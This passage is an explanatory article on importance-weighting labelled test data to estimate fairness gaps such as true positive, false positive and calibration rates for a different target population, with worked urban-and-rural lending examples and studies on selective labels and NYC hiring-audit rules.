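# Re-weighting test data to audit a model's fairness on a different population

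## Why can a fairness audit be wrong for the people a model actually serves?

A fairness audit checks whether a machine-learning model treats groups of people differently, most often racial groups, the sexes or age bands. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers all use models that should be checked this way. The auditor collects past cases with known outcomes, runs the model on them, and compares its decisions with those outcomes separately for each group. The result describes the people in the test cases, and it holds for the people the model will serve only if the two populations are alike in the ways that matter. Often they are not. The test cases may come from a different hospital, an earlier year, or only the people whom an earlier selection process accepted.

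### What an audit measures

Most of these models are classifiers, which take a person's features X (income, credit history, symptoms) and return a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ. A classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1 and returns a yes when the score passes a threshold. The label Y is the true outcome, which is 1 if the borrower repays or the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The group attribute A records the person's protected group. The common fairness metrics are calculated from four rates, each computed within one group.

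| Rate | Meaning within one group | Criterion when groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all members who get a yes | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of members with Y = 1 who get a yes | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of members with Y = 0 who get a yes | Equalized odds, if the TPR is equal too |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of members with a yes who have Y = 1 | Predictive parity |

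A fairness gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior ProbabilityShift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) defines all of these rates in one notation and adds the group's prevalence, π, the share of its members with Y = 1. The fairness criteria express different ideas of fair treatment. Demographic parity requires that groups get a yes equally often, whatever their outcomes. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who merit the yes, such as applicants who would repay. Predictive parity requires that a yes be equally likely to be correct in every group. An auditor can compute the selection rate from predictions alone, but needs labels to compute the TPR, FPR and PPV (the group error rates, from here on).

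### The people tested and the people served

Labels are scarce. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan goes bad, and a hospital confirms a diagnosis only in the patients it examines. So the auditor uses a test set of available labelled cases, which come from a source population. But the auditor wants to know whether the model is fair to a target population, the people it will be used on, whose labels are usually missing.

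In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues give the example of a healthcare dataset that comes mostly from urban hospitals and so may not represent rural patients. A larger urban sample would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate for the wrong population. In their synthetic tests, where they controlled how far the labelled data departed from the target, the average error in uncorrected fairness gaps reached 0.25 to 0.4 at the strongest departure. They built those datasets to be challenging, so errors of that size may not be typical, but they would be larger than most gaps an auditor might be looking for. The error can go in either direction, so an unfair model may pass the audit or a fair one may fail it.

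Statisticians classify differences between the source and target populations by what stays fixed. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of features changes, but the chance of each label given the features and group stays the same. Suppose a lender opens a branch in a university town. Applicants there are younger and have shorter credit histories, but they are as likely to repay as similar applicants elsewhere with the same history and income.

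Under *label shift*, the share of each label changes, while the distribution of features given the label and group stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan describe a hospital whose risk model dates from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group and no more common in another, but sick patients still present as they did before. The assumption suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning explains.

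Under *conditional shift*, the probability of the label given the features and group changes. In a recession, for example, applicants default more often than applicants with identical files did the year before.

These categories overlap. During a flu outbreak, the same cough is more likely to mean flu, so label shift normally also changes the probability of the label given the features. The new prevalence in each group is enough to describe this kind of conditional shift. The recession is much harder to handle because there may be no such stable quantity to describe it.

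### Why a fixed model's gap moves

A group's error rate is an average over its members, so it can change when the mix of members changes. Suppose a lending model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants with long credit histories and 50% of those with short ones, in both of two groups. In the test set, 80% of the creditworthy people in each group have long histories. The true positive rate (TPR) is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 in both groups, and the equal opportunity gap is zero. In the target population, the first group has the same mix, but only 40% of the creditworthy people in the second group have long histories. The second group's TPR is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, which creates a gap of 16 percentage points even though the model is unchanged. If the two populations were swapped, the audit would report a gap that doesn't exist in the target population.

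Label shift moves different metrics. If the features of sick patients and of healthy patients stay the same within each group, so do the model's scores for them, and the TPR and FPR carry over from source to target exactly. The selection rate does not, because it mixes the two:

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

PPV is the first term of that sum divided by the whole, so it changes too. Suppose a diagnostic model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, and 20% of each group has the disease. The model flags 32% of each group, and half of those flags are correct. If prevalence in one group then doubles to 40%, the model flags 44% of that group, and 73% of those flags are correct. Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity and predictive parity no longer do. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that does better than chance in both groups cannot satisfy demographic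 parity at two different sets of prevalences unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly.

An auditor can use the equal opportunity gap from the test set without adjustment if they are confident of label shift within groups, but not if they suspect covariate shift. They can't tell from the test set alone which kind of shift has occurred.

A fairness gap measured at one site may not hold at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained chest X-ray models on data from Boston and tested them on datasets from other places. In one case, the difference in false positive rates between women and men was indistinguishable from zero on the Boston data but 3.2 percentage points on another hospital's data. For five of the 16 combinations of diagnostic task and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps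 on the Boston data tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Real deployments seldom involve only one kind of shift, and here disease prevalence and the images both differed between sites, so the change in patient mix explains some unknown part of these results.

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested a Stanford model of prolonged opioid use after surgery on patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, where the outcome was more than twice as common (34.3% against 14.7%). They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC was equal across groups at Stanford but slightly unequal among the veterans, for example 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for the rest. If only the prevalence within each group had changed (label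 shift), each group's AUROC would have stayed the same, so the higher prevalence cannot by itself explain a new disparity. The disparity may also have existed at Stanford, since a difference of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed in its test set of 8,301 patients, which was much smaller than the veterans' cohort of 397,150.

### When an earlier decision chose the test set

In many of the settings where people worry most about fairness, past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. A bank observes repayment only for the applicants it approved. A court learns who fails to appear only among the defendants it released, and child welfare agencies build their tools on the cases that caseworkers screened in. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) was the first paper to state clearly how this affects fairness metrics. Zadrozny (2004) had already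 studied how to evaluate classifiers under selection bias, without regard to fairness, and Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) had studied such "selective labels" without asking whether the resulting decision rule was fair.

Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half in an advantaged group and half in an underprivileged one. Each applicant has two features, number of bank accounts and number of delinquent payments, both on a normalised scale. On average, the advantaged group scores one unit higher on accounts and one unit lower on delinquencies. More accounts raise the chance of repayment and more delinquencies lower it, with slightly different strengths in the two groups. Past approvals followed the same formula, so an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying had a 70% chance of approval. Kallus and Zhou then hid the outcomes of everyone the lender had turned down. Because approval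 depended only on features and group, applicants who share both repay at the same rate among the approved (the source) as among all applicants (the target). The source and target therefore differ only by covariate shift.

Next, as a conscientious lender might, they scored applicants by their chance of repaying and gave each group its own threshold, chosen to equalize the TPR among approved applicants. An audit of the approved applicants would find perfect equal opportunity. Among all applicants, every classifier adjusted this way to a common TPR between 0.58 and 0.95 disadvantaged the underprivileged group, approving a smaller share of its creditworthy members.

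An audit can be wrong because the old screen favoured high scores, so creditworthy people who passed it score higher than creditworthy people in general. A threshold that admits 80% of the creditworthy people who passed the screen therefore admits a smaller share of all creditworthy people. The drop is larger in the underprivileged group, whose scores were lower to begin with. Suppose the true positive rate (TPR) is 80% for both groups in the screened data, but 74% for one and 66% for the other in the full population. The audit then shows no gap, although the real gap is 8 points. Kallus and Zhou prove that, in general, the gap left after adjustment equals the difference between the two groups' changes in TPR.

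The thresholds show the same pattern. For every threshold on the advantaged group, the matching threshold on the underprivileged group was higher than the one the full data would have given, and higher than the one Kallus and Zhou obtained by re-weighting the approved cases to resemble all applicants. They then applied the method to New York police stops.

This is a simulation whose designers chose the coefficients, and a different history of approvals could produce a smaller error or one that favours the other group. The error is still worrying because it arose under ordinary conditions. The lender treated applicants with the same chance of repaying alike, and the auditor made no mistake in arithmetic.

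### Selection rates need no labels

Demographic parity avoids this problem because an auditor can compute it directly on unlabelled data from the target population, by running the model on those people's features and comparing the share of each group that gets a yes. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues leave it out of their correction method for this reason. The direct calculation works under covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift because it doesn't use the true outcomes. It requires a representative sample of the target population and a record of each person's group. An auditor who has both would only add noise and assumptions by re-weighting a test set to estimate the selection-rate gap. However, the direct calculation cannot show whether the model's errors fall more heavily on one group.

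Even so, regulators do not always require the direct count. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set the detailed requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Neither calculation needs an outcome label, so an employer that already uses the tool and knows its applicants' race and sex could measure both on its own applicants.

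The rule allows an audit to use data on people other than those the tool will assess. Its main requirement is "historical data" from actual use of the tool, but the data may come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In the rule's worked example, a vendor supplies pooled data on 2,571 applicants of known sex, and the tool selects 48% of the men and 47% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.979 for women. A first-time user could rely on that figure even if none of its own applicants were in the pool. The agency's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the pooled employers need not be hiring for similar work. A tool that selects men and women at similar rates across a pool of retail and clerical jobs might not do so among applicants for engineering posts.

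For tools that produce a score, the rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the sample median. The pooled applicants therefore determine the cut-off as well as the rates, and that cut-off may be far from the one a particular employer uses.

Where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the rule permits "test data", which it defines as any audit data that is not historical. DCWP requires only an explanation of where such data came from, and leaves the auditor to judge statistical significance. The definition seems broad enough to include a first-time user's own past applications, run through the tool before launch, which would be the most relevant sample that user could offer. But the applicants' race and sex would have to be on record, because DCWP does not allow auditors to use inferred or imputed values.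 The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

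## How do importance weights turn test results into an estimate for the target population?

An auditor often has both a labelled test set and the features of some people in the target population. To combine them, importance weighting counts each test case more or less heavily depending on how common that kind of person is in the target population. The auditor then calculates the usual rates from the weighted counts.

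### The identity for a mean

Take a simple average first. Sort people into kinds, such as urban and rural, and let p(x) be the share of kind x in the source population and q(x) its share in the target. Let m(x) be the average, among people of kind x, of whatever the auditor is measuring. If m(x) is the same in both populations, then

target average = Σ q(x) m(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × m(x)

The second step multiplies and divides by p(x), which doesn't change the quantity but rewrites it as an average over the source population, with each person's value multiplied by q(x)/p(x). This ratio is the importance weight, w(x). If people with features x make up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, each has a weight of 3. For continuous features such as income, p(x) and q(x) are densities rather than shares, so the weight is a density ratio.

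The identity requires overlap, meaning that p(x) is nonzero wherever q(x) is. When the measured quantity involves the label, it also requires covariate shift, so that m(x) is the same in both populations. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces the use of these weights under covariate shift to Shimodaira (2000) and applies the identity to prediction risk, the average loss a model incurs. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses it for a classifier's overall error in the target population. For the fairness constraint, that paper instead looks for a set of features on which the constraint has the same value in both populations. Someone training a new model can choose features this way, but an auditor cannot change the model and so has to apply the weights to the group rates.

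### From a mean to a true positive rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is an average over the positives in a group, and nobody knows who the positives in the target are. The way round this is to write the rate as a ratio of two averages over the whole group:

TPR = (share of the group who are positive and get a yes) / (share of the group who are positive)

Each share is the mean of a variable that equals 1 for some members and 0 for the rest, so the identity applies to both. Replacing the averages with sums over the group's test cases gives the estimator:

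weighted TPR = Σ wᵢ Yᵢ Ŷᵢ / Σ wᵢ Yᵢ

Cases with Y = 0 drop out of both sums, so the estimate is the total weight of the labelled positives who got a yes, divided by the total weight of all labelled positives. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for sensitivity, the medical name for the TPR. It pools several source studies.

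*Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) points out that unweighted true and false positive rates are inconsistent under covariate shift, meaning they converge to the wrong value as the source sample grows. The weighted rates converge to the correct value if the weights are correct.

### An urban and rural example

Suppose group b has 200 labelled test cases, 160 urban and 40 rural, and half of each are qualified. The model approves 90% of the qualified urban people and 60% of the qualified rural people. In the target population, only 30% of group b is urban. The urban weight is therefore 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, and the rural weight is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5.

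| Qualified members of group b | Cases | Approved | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 80 | 72 | 0.375 | 30 | 27 |
| Rural | 20 | 12 | 3.5 | 70 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | | 100 | 69 |

The unweighted TPR is 84/100 = 0.84 and the weighted TPR is 69/100 = 0.69.

Group a has 1,000 qualified test cases, 800 urban and 200 rural. The model approves them at the same rates as in group b, 90% for urban and 60% for rural, which gives 720 + 120 = 840 approvals and a TPR of 0.84. Group a is also 80% urban and 20% rural in the target population, so its weights are all 1 and its TPR stays at 0.84. The equal opportunity gap between the groups is 0 on the raw test set and 0.15 after weighting. The weighted gap is much less certain than the raw one because the 20 qualified rural people in group b now carry 70% of their group's weight.

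Kallus and Zhou prove that a group's TPR is higher in the target population than in the test set exactly when the positives the model caught have a larger average weight than the positives it missed. An auditor can use this to predict which way the rate will move. In group b, the model caught 72 urban and 12 rural people, whose average weight is 0.82. It missed 8 urban and 8 rural people, whose average weight is 1.94, so the group's TPR must be lower in the target population than in the test set.

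The weights come from the mix of all members of the group, qualified or not, because the auditor cannot see who is qualified in the target. The formula still produces the right mix of qualified people. If only a quarter of rural people in group b were qualified, the test set would contain 80 qualified urban people and 10 qualified rural people, with total weights of 30 and 35. The weighted TPR would be (27 + 21) / 65 = 0.74. In the target, 15% of the group would be urban and qualified and 17.5% rural and qualified, which gives the same 0.74. Ignoring the labels and averaging the urban and rural TPRs of 90% and 60% in the target's 30-to-70 mix would incorrectly give 0.69.

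### What to divide by

The weighted TPR is a ratio estimator whose numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample. Each is right on average across repeated test sets from the same source, but the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, so the estimate is slightly biased. It is also consistent, meaning its error vanishes as the test set grows. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on weights in survey experiments, shows that the bias of such estimators shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias hardly matters in a large sample. If the 200 cases in group b are a random draw from a source that is 80% urban, the usual approximation puts the bias at about 0.002, which is trivial next to a gap of 0.15. The bias can be larger when weights and outcomes are strongly related.

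Survey statisticians have an unbiased alternative, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It divides the weighted total by a number fixed in advance, which is the population size or, for weights that average 1 in the source, the sample size. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) compares the two on ten people who all have the value 1. One of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in the sample, and the other nine each have a 50% chance. If four of those nine appear, each has a weight of 2, so Horvitz–Thompson gives 8/10 = 0.8. If the unlikely person appears as well, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. Hájek gives exactly 1 in both cases because the large weight enters the denominator too. For the same reason, a Hájek estimate of an error rate always lies between 0 and 1.

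Dividing by the sum of the weights (the Hájek estimator) usually gives a lower variance than dividing by n, but *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that it doesn't always. The large-sample variance formula in Khan and Ugander's paper implies that the Hájek estimator has the higher variance only when the heavily weighted cases have an average outcome below about half the overall mean. The rural approval rate of 60% is well above that. Khan and Ugander also propose a mix of the two denominators, with proportions estimated from the data, and prove that in large samples it does at least as well as either. In Monte Carlo simulation, dividing by n has a theoretical advantage. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, explains that if the quantity being averaged is never negative, an ideal sampling distribution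 can remove all the variance from that version, while the ratio version always keeps some. This seldom matters in an audit, because the auditor usually has to accept whatever test set exists.

Dividing by a count causes a more basic problem for a TPR. The obvious count is the number of labelled positives, but their weights average 1 only if the group's prevalence is the same in source and target. Otherwise the result is the TPR multiplied by the ratio of target prevalence to source prevalence. In the main example the prevalence is 50% in both, so the weighted and unweighted totals are both 100 and either gives the same TPR. In the variant where only a quarter of rural people are qualified, dividing by the 90 labelled positives gives 48/90 = 0.53 instead of 0.74. Correcting this would require the target prevalence, which the auditor normally does not know, but dividing by the sum of the positives'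 weights builds in an estimate of it.

### Weights that are right up to a constant

The ratio form has another advantage, which Kallus and Zhou state as their Proposition 6. They write the weight as

p(x, a) = P(in the target | x, a) / P(in the labelled data | x, a)

for a person with features x in group a. The proposition is that an auditor can replace p(x, a) with r(a) × p(x, a), where r(a) is any positive number that depends only on the group, and still get the right true and false positive rates. It assumes that the prediction uses only the features and the group (perhaps with some randomness), and that once these are known, the label has no further bearing on who is in either population. The proof applies the weighting identity to the numerator and the denominator. The factor r(a) then appears in every term of both sums and cancels. In the example, weights of 3 and 28 have the same ratio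 as 0.375 and 3.5, and they give 552/800 = 0.69 again.

An auditor can compare error rates between groups without knowing each group's share of the target population. Kallus and Zhou accept either the ratio of the joint densities of features and group or the ratio of feature densities within each group. The two ratios differ only by a factor that is constant within each group, which the method allows.

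When the target population includes everyone who was eligible for a label, each labelled person's weight is one divided by their chance of having a label. If loan applicants have a label only when approved, an approved applicant who had a 20% chance of approval counts five times, and one who had a 70% chance counts about 1.43 times. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* uses this method for hospital admissions, some of which have no known outcome to test a model against. It estimates each admission's chance of having a label, then weights the labelled admissions by the inverse of that chance to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of 12 models across all admissions.

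An error in the weights does not cancel if it varies within a group, for example if the weights are too low for rural people but right for urban people. A single TPR for both groups also needs weights on a common scale, because r(a) and r(b) would otherwise change how much each group contributes.

Kallus and Zhou also conclude that if the chance of entering the test set depends only on a person's group, every member of a group has the same weight, and the group's weighted rates equal its raw ones. Having too few members of group b in the test set therefore makes that group's rates noisy but does not bias them. The rates are biased when the members of group b in the test set are unrepresentative of the group in the target population.

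Kallus and Zhou tested the method on records from Stop, Question, and Frisk, a programme in which New York police stopped and sometimes searched pedestrians. The records cover only the people officers stopped, while the target was the city's whole population. They trained a model to predict that a search would find no weapon, then set thresholds so that it wrongly flagged 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in the stop data. Next they weighted each stop by the share of residents with its combination of precinct and race, divided by the share of stops with that combination, and capped the weights at 10. After weighting, the estimated share of innocent people wrongly flagged was 11% for white people, 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. Since innocence is the positive label, this is a TPR gap of up to 9 points, compared with no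 gap in the unweighted data.

Because the weights use only precinct and race, those numbers depend on the strong assumption that the people stopped in each precinct resemble its other residents of the same race in every other feature the model uses. Some of those features are the officers' recorded reasons for suspicion, which exist only for people who were stopped.

### The other metrics

The same reasoning gives an estimator for each of the other common metrics. All the sums below are over test cases in one group.

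| Metric | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Weight of positives with a yes | Weight of all positives |
| False positive rate | Weight of negatives with a yes | Weight of all negatives |
| Positive predictive value | Weight of positives with a yes | Weight of everyone with a yes |
| Calibration in a score bin | Weight of positives in the bin | Weight of everyone in the bin |
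| AUC | Products of weights over positive–negative pairs in the right order | Products of weights over all positive–negative pairs |

Suppose the model also approves 20% of the unqualified urban people in group b (16 of 80) and 10% of the unqualified rural people (2 of 20). The raw false positive rate (FPR) is then 0.18. The weighted approvals are 16 × 0.375 + 2 × 3.5 = 13 out of 100, so the FPR falls to 0.13. The positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 84/102 = 0.82 to 69/82 = 0.84. Moving to a more rural population lowers the group's TPR by 15 points but slightly raises its PPV, so an auditor who corrects one metric cannot assume that the others change in the same way.

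Steingrimsson and colleagues also give a version of the PPV whose denominator is the group's selection rate in the target, which can be measured without labels. In the example, the model approves 41% of group b in the target, and the weighted true positives are 69 out of 200 cases, or 34.5%. Dividing 34.5% by 41% gives 0.84, as before. But the scale of the weights now matters because a common factor no longer cancels, and weights of 3 and 28 would produce a PPV of 6.7. Whichever version is used, comparing the selection rate in the weighted test set with the one in the target is a useful check. If they are far apart, the weights are probably wrong or the sample is too small.

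Weights can depend on the label instead of the features. Under label shift within groups, each positive's weight is its group's target prevalence divided by the group's source prevalence, and each negative's weight is the corresponding ratio for negatives. These weights cancel out of the TPR and the FPR, so both stay the same in the target population, but they don't cancel out of the PPV, because its denominator includes both positives and negatives. In the earlier example of a disease whose prevalence doubles to 40%, the weights are 2 for the sick and 0.75 for the healthy, and they reproduce the PPV of 73%.

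Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. A score is calibrated if about 70% of the people who score near 0.7 are positives, and likewise at other values. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) divides the scores into bins and estimates the target share of positives in each bin as a weighted average. Suppose that 50 people in group b score near 0.7, of whom 40 are urban (30 of them qualified) and 10 are rural (5 of them qualified). The raw share is 35/50 = 0.70, which matches the score. The weighted share is (11.25 + 17.5) / 50 = 0.575, so the score is much too high for the target. The raw share hides this because the score is too high for rural people, who are rarer in the test set than in the target. If the score equalled each person's true chance of being positive given their features and group, it would stay calibrated under any covariate shift.

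AUC compares two people at a time, a positive and a negative, so each pair gets the product of their two weights. Multiplying makes the weights more uneven. A pair of rural people in group b has a weight of 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 and a pair of urban people has a weight of 0.14, a ratio of 87 to 1. Suppose a model gives a qualified urban person a score of 0.9, a qualified rural person 0.6, an unqualified urban person 0.5 and an unqualified rural person 0.7. It orders three of the four pairs correctly, so the unweighted AUC is 0.75. But it gets the pair of rural people wrong, and that pair has most of the weight, so the weighted AUC is only 0.18. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, developed estimators of AUC for a target population, and Steingrimsson and colleagues extended them to several source studies. Liu, Mao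 and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking*, complain that researchers rarely treat AUC as a property of a particular population, although it can mislead when the patient mix differs.

Steingrimsson and colleagues tested all the estimators on 1,000 simulated datasets with known true values. The unweighted estimates were off by 6% to 200% of the true value, depending on the metric, while the weighted ones were nearly unbiased. The simulation was designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, so its results are stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that the method will work well on real data.

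They then evaluated a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The labelled data came from two large American screening trials, and the target population was everyone in the United States who met one trial's entry criteria. A national health survey included 219 such people, representing about 8.5 million. They were less healthy than the trial participants, and 28% had heart disease, compared with 12% or 13% in the trials.

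| Metric | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.613 | 0.834 |
| False positive rate | 0.327 | 0.598 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.700 | 0.680 |

The AUC barely changed, but the true and false positive rates both rose by more than 20 points. This is probably because less healthy people get higher risk scores, so more of them pass a threshold chosen on trial data, whether or not they develop cancer. Steingrimsson and colleagues did not compare protected groups, but a shift this large in only one group would create a gap larger than most audits look for, and an auditor who checked only the AUC would miss it. The analysis has no cancer outcomes for the survey participants, so the weighted figures can't be checked directly. Two other estimators, one that models the chance of cancer instead of the weights and one that models both, gave a true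 positive rate of 0.84. That agreement makes it less likely that the weights were badly estimated, but all three methods assume that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to develop cancer inside and outside the trials.

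## Under what conditions is the correction valid?

Every weighted error rate depends on an assumption about labels. It also needs test cases of every relevant kind within each group, the same measurement methods in both populations, and a representative sample of the target population. An auditor can check some of these conditions with ordinary data, but checking the assumption about labels requires outcomes from the target population, which are usually missing.

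### Stable labels and predictions

The auditor computes the weights from some weighting variables, V, such as location or income, together with the group A. Weighting gives each group the target's mix of V and takes everything else about its members from the test set. For the true positive rate (TPR) to come out right, two shares must therefore be the same in source and target among group members with the same V: the share who are positive, and the share who are positive and get a yes. The false positive rate (FPR) needs the same for negatives. Together, these requirements mean that the label and the prediction must have the same joint distribution in both populations:

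P(Y, Ŷ | V, A) in the source = P(Y, Ŷ | V, A) in the target

A weighted rate may still be right when this condition fails, because errors can cancel, but an auditor has no reason to assume they will.

The condition is simpler when V includes every model input. People who share V and A then get the same prediction, so only P(Y | V, A) has to be stable, which is the covariate shift assumption. When V leaves out some inputs, this assumption is not enough. Suppose the lender's model in the urban–rural example also uses income, but the auditor weights by location alone. Rural members of group b must have the same income distribution in the target as in the test set, and the same relation between income and repayment. Otherwise the 60% approval rate for qualified rural people will not hold in the target.

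An auditor can test the part of the condition that concerns predictions by running the model on the target sample and checking whether the share of yes predictions at each value of V within each group matches the share in the test set. A clear difference means that V omits something relevant. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the labels may still be distributed differently. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* compares the label assumption to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in causal inference. Neither assumption can be tested without the unobserved outcomes.

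An auditor can still judge whether the label assumption is plausible by examining how the test set was created. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, analysed this for data filtered by past decisions. If a lending algorithm made those decisions from recorded features, then for any given features and group, approved applicants are as likely to repay as applicants overall, even if the algorithm discriminated by group. Human decisions are harder to handle because they may depend on unrecorded information. For example, a judge may notice whether a defendant's family came to court, which may also affect whether the defendant reoffends. If such information directly affects the outcome, no method can recover the relation between features and outcomes from the filtered cases, however many there are.

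Kallus and Zhou defend the assumption by arguing that lenders and judges cannot see outcomes in advance. But the assumption can still fail if a decision-maker uses information that helps predict the outcome and is missing from the data. They concede that applicants may select themselves out, for example when creditworthy people take a better offer elsewhere.

This failure can differ between groups, which makes it especially dangerous in a fairness audit. Suppose half the applicants with a given file are strong and repay 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and repay 50% of the time. A loan officer who can tell them apart in an interview approves both kinds in group a, but only the strong ones in group b. The recorded repayment rates are then 70% for group a and 90% for group b, although the true rate is 70% in both. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general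 version of this result. The higher the bar a biased lender or employer sets for a group, the more the outcomes of accepted applicants overstate those of similar applicants in general. Weights computed from the recorded features cannot remove the error, because everyone with the same file gets the same weight.

### Overlap within each group

The test set must contain every kind of person found in the target population, a condition called overlap. If a kind is missing, its weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no cases to apply the weight to. Overlap has to hold within each group separately. For example, a test set with hundreds of rural people in group a and none in group b contains no evidence about rural people in group b. The test set can include kinds of people that the target lacks, because they get a weight of zero.

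Kallus and Zhou's simulated lender satisfied overlap because it gave every applicant some chance of approval. A lender with a strict cut-off violates overlap because nobody below the cut-off has a repayment record.

An auditor can check for overlap by tabulating both samples by group and V. This is easy when V has a few categories, but with dozens of features almost everyone is unique, and the auditor has to judge whether each target person has close enough neighbours in the test set. A cell may also be empty only because the sample is small, in which case more data would fill it.

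Adding a variable to V often makes the stable-label assumption more plausible, because it accounts for more of what past decision-makers saw. But it also divides people into finer categories, which can make overlap harder to satisfy. If the loan officer's interview notes were on file, the auditor could compare the groups' strong and weak applicants separately, which would fix the repayment rates above. Overlap would then fail, however, because group b has no approved weak applicants.

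### Measurement and the target sample

The weight for rural people compares their share of each dataset, so "rural" must mean the same thing in both. The model's inputs must also match, or the same person could get different predictions in the two places. If one hospital diagnoses a disease by biopsy and another by eye, a prediction that counts as correct at the first may count as wrong at the second. Group membership must also be recorded the same way. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) compared skin cases from the United States, where clinicians recorded most patients' sex, with cases from Colombia, where patients reported their own.

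An auditor can rarely tell from the data alone whether a difference between two populations comes from the people or from how they were measured. Higher recorded temperatures at one site could mean sicker patients or different thermometers. Documentation of how each site takes its measurements helps, and so does measuring some people with both methods.

The auditor also needs to know the target's mix of V within each group. Goel and colleagues prove that filtered data cannot supply this mix, even when the relation between features and outcomes is recoverable, so it has to come from another source, such as the rejected applications or a census. If the outside sample is skewed, for example because it reached only people with internet access, the weights will make the test set resemble that sample instead of the target. An auditor can check the sample against published totals, but only for characteristics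 those totals include, such as age or region. The sample has to be representative within each group, but it can contain the groups in the wrong proportions, because a factor that is constant within a group cancels out of that group's rates.

### Why the weights must depend on group

In the urban–rural example, the test set is 80% urban in both groups, while the target is 80% urban in group a and 30% urban in group b. Suppose the target has equal numbers of each group, so that it is 55% urban overall. If an auditor computes the weights without using group, every urban case gets a weight of 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.6875 and every rural case gets 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25, regardless of group.

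| | Raw test set | Weights from location alone | Weights from location and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, group a | 0.84 | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| TPR, group b | 0.84 | 0.765 | 0.69 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Weighting by location alone shifts both groups' figures equally, so the gap stays at 0. A different balance of groups in the target would change the 0.765 but not the gap, because the two groups have the same mix and the same approval rates in the test set. The weights also make the figure for group a wrong, although it was correct before weighting.

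A routine check of the overall mix would miss this mistake, because the weighted test set and the target are both 55% urban. The auditor has to compare the mix within each group, where the weighted members of group b are 55% urban instead of the target's 30%.

Leaving group membership out of the weights is safe if, at each location, the test set over-represents or under-represents both groups to the same degree. This might hold when a hospital draws test cases at random from each district's patients. It is unlikely to hold when officials chose the cases and may have treated the groups differently.

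The label assumption is another reason to include group. Goel and colleagues consider a case where group affects the outcome directly, for example because employees face discrimination after being hired. The chance of success given features and group is then the same among hires as among all applicants, but the chance given features alone generally differs because the two groups make up different proportions of hires and applicants.

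### Choosing weighting variables with a causal graph

The right choice of V depends on how the two populations came to differ, and source data alone cannot settle that. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* proves this with a small example. The group A is 0 or 1, and C is 0 in the source and 1 in the target:

X = A + γ × C × A + noise

Y = X + A + noise

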